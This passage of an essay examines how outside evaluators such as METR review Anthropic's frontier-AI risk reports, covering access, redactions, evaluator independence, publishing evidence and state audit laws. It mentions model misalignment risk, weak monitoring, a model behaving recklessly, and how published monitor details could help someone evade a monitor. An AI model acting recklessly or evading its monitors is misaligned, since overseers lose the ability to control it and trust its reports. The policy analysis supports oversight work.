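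Still, no human could search so many messages and so much code in 24 minutes, and a reviewer who reads only the draft will miss omissions. Anthropic could measure how well this works by deleting ten important facts from a draft and counting how many Claude notices. It could also give the same job to another company's model. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would mean showing Anthropic's internal messages to a competitor's product.

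### What other developers disclose

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have internal reviews, but they have published more about who takes part than about what the reviewers think. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leadership decides whether to accept them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework names several internal councils that may have to approve the company's response when a model becomes dangerously capable.

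On paper, these arrangements resemble Anthropic's, and OpenAI's division between advisers and deciders is arguably clearer. But a reader of an OpenAI system card normally can't find out whether anyone in the advisory group disagreed, or what its advice changed. Readers of Anthropic's pilot report could compare its argument with the reviewers' criticism. That makes Anthropic's internal reviews easier to judge, but it doesn't show that they are more rigorous, since a company could argue fiercely in private and publish only the outcome.

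METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR wrote that they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked. However, METR did not design the pilot to hold the companies robustly to account.

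### Right answer, weak evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. It has repeatedly agreed with the company's conclusion while criticising the argument for it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risk from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Anthropic's argument also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before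 it could do all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. An internal reviewer might have caught the miscounted answer too, but evidently none did before METR received the report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

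METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different part of the August report. In this part, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight.

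The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This is a serious criticism because limited capability gives less reassurance with every new model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

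Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made only minor changes in response to its comments and did not change their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but a veto still makes the whole series of reviews harder to interpret, because the public might never hear of a review that the company had blocked. The reviewers did disclose the terms, and they expected future work to have different ones.

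### Better access, less to show

When that review appeared, Anthropic had already begun to let METR see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announces that a METR team now has "employee-like access". METR used this kind of access for two works it published on 5 November.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference was partly due to how Anthropic presented its estimate. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of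 two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But the public received a summary that left out the doubt, as the bank's board did when it read that the loan model had "passed validation".

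The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looks at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

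The October reviewers had little access but their report had no redactions, while the November team had extensive access but could share little of what it learned. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help competitors do the same, and METR itself regards that acceleration as a source of risk. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement, which matters a lot here because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what to make of it.

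### Should outside evaluators work inside the company?

The deeper access followed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI was improving faster than companies could make it safe. As a first step, he wanted every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Nolan (2026) described the commitment as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

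The main argument for embedding evaluators is that they can read internal messages and talk to engineers, and so can find things nobody thought to include in a report. A reviewer who sees only the finished report depends on the company to know what belongs in it. Outside scrutiny can also help before the evaluators have read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff discovered the transcripts containing a fourth intrusion while gathering files for METR.

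Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No". He makes several objections:

- METR's staff are too close to the people they evaluate. METR itself has disclosed that some have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.
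- METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, by its own account, while Anthropic employs thousands.
- It isn't financially independent. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. The foundation's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.
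- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

Gyges overstates some of this. He calls the comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie", though Amodei mentioned it in half a sentence as a precedent. He concedes that he can't prove anyone intended the $10 million for METR. An evaluator also doesn't need as many staff as the company it evaluates, just as an accountant doesn't need to recheck every sale. METR's published reviews are also more critical than one would expect from a captive evaluator. It called one report inadequate and another far from adequate, and it corrected the impression given by a third.

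But METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in each of these cases, and a slightly too friendly reviewer might do the same, criticising the method freely but never quite rejecting the result. We can't tell from the reviews whether METR was too friendly, because the conclusions may simply have been right. Gyges treats METR's lack of legal power as the least of his objections, but it seems the most important. In the regulators' terms, METR has the expertise for effective challenge and a disputed degree of independence, but no standing to make Anthropic change a model. It can publish its criticism and hope that embarrassment prompts Anthropic to act.

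Anthropic has tried to meet some of these concerns. It writes that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It says it is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Using several evaluators makes it harder for any one of them to be lenient without being noticed. However, Accenture is an odd choice for an independent evaluator, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude.

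Anthropic describes its goal as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and "what the company itself understands". This would remove external opacity for a few trusted people. But if Anthropic's own researchers don't know why a model behaved recklessly, access alone won't give an evaluator the explanation. The evaluator will still learn that the researchers don't know, which is useful, and may think of an experiment they missed.

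### Publish the evidence?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of verification is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026), because evaluators can verify only precise claims. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can.

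She gives three reasons. Companies could copy each other's safety practices, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join in. And everyone could judge the evaluators, because a lazy or overly friendly investigation is hard to spot if the evaluators publish only a verdict.

The third reason answers Gyges better than any assurance about METR's independence, because it matters much less who the evaluators' friends are if readers can examine the evidence. But METR's November assessment shows how hard it is to make that possible. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and had pointed to METR's report on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as a case where a careful reader could judge the evidence almost as well as she could. Few readers could do that with the November assessment,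 because its most informative evidence is missing.

Part of the disagreement would go away if companies treated different kinds of evidence differently. A description of how a monitor works and how often it misses something mostly helps other companies to be safer, though it may also help someone trying to evade the monitor. Anthropic has a stronger case for withholding a description of how AI doubled a research team's speed, because that mostly helps other companies to go faster. It would be useful to know how much of what Anthropic redacts is of each kind.

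### What state laws require

A law could make some of these voluntary arrangements mandatory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that legislation should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of development. If legislators adopted this, a company could no longer drop evaluation altogether, though it might still be able to replace an evaluator it disliked.

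American states have so far concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance and use of outside assessors. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. But SB 53 doesn't require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

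Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require such audits.

The value of an audit will depend heavily on what the auditors check against. A company's own safety framework is the obvious standard, but the company wrote it and may be able to revise it before the audit. The framework may also set few requirements that a company could fail. An auditor can check a promise that staff will review every flagged transcript from a hacking test within seven days, because she can count the transcripts and check the dates. If the framework promises only "appropriate monitoring", she has no specific requirement to test, and the developer will pass.
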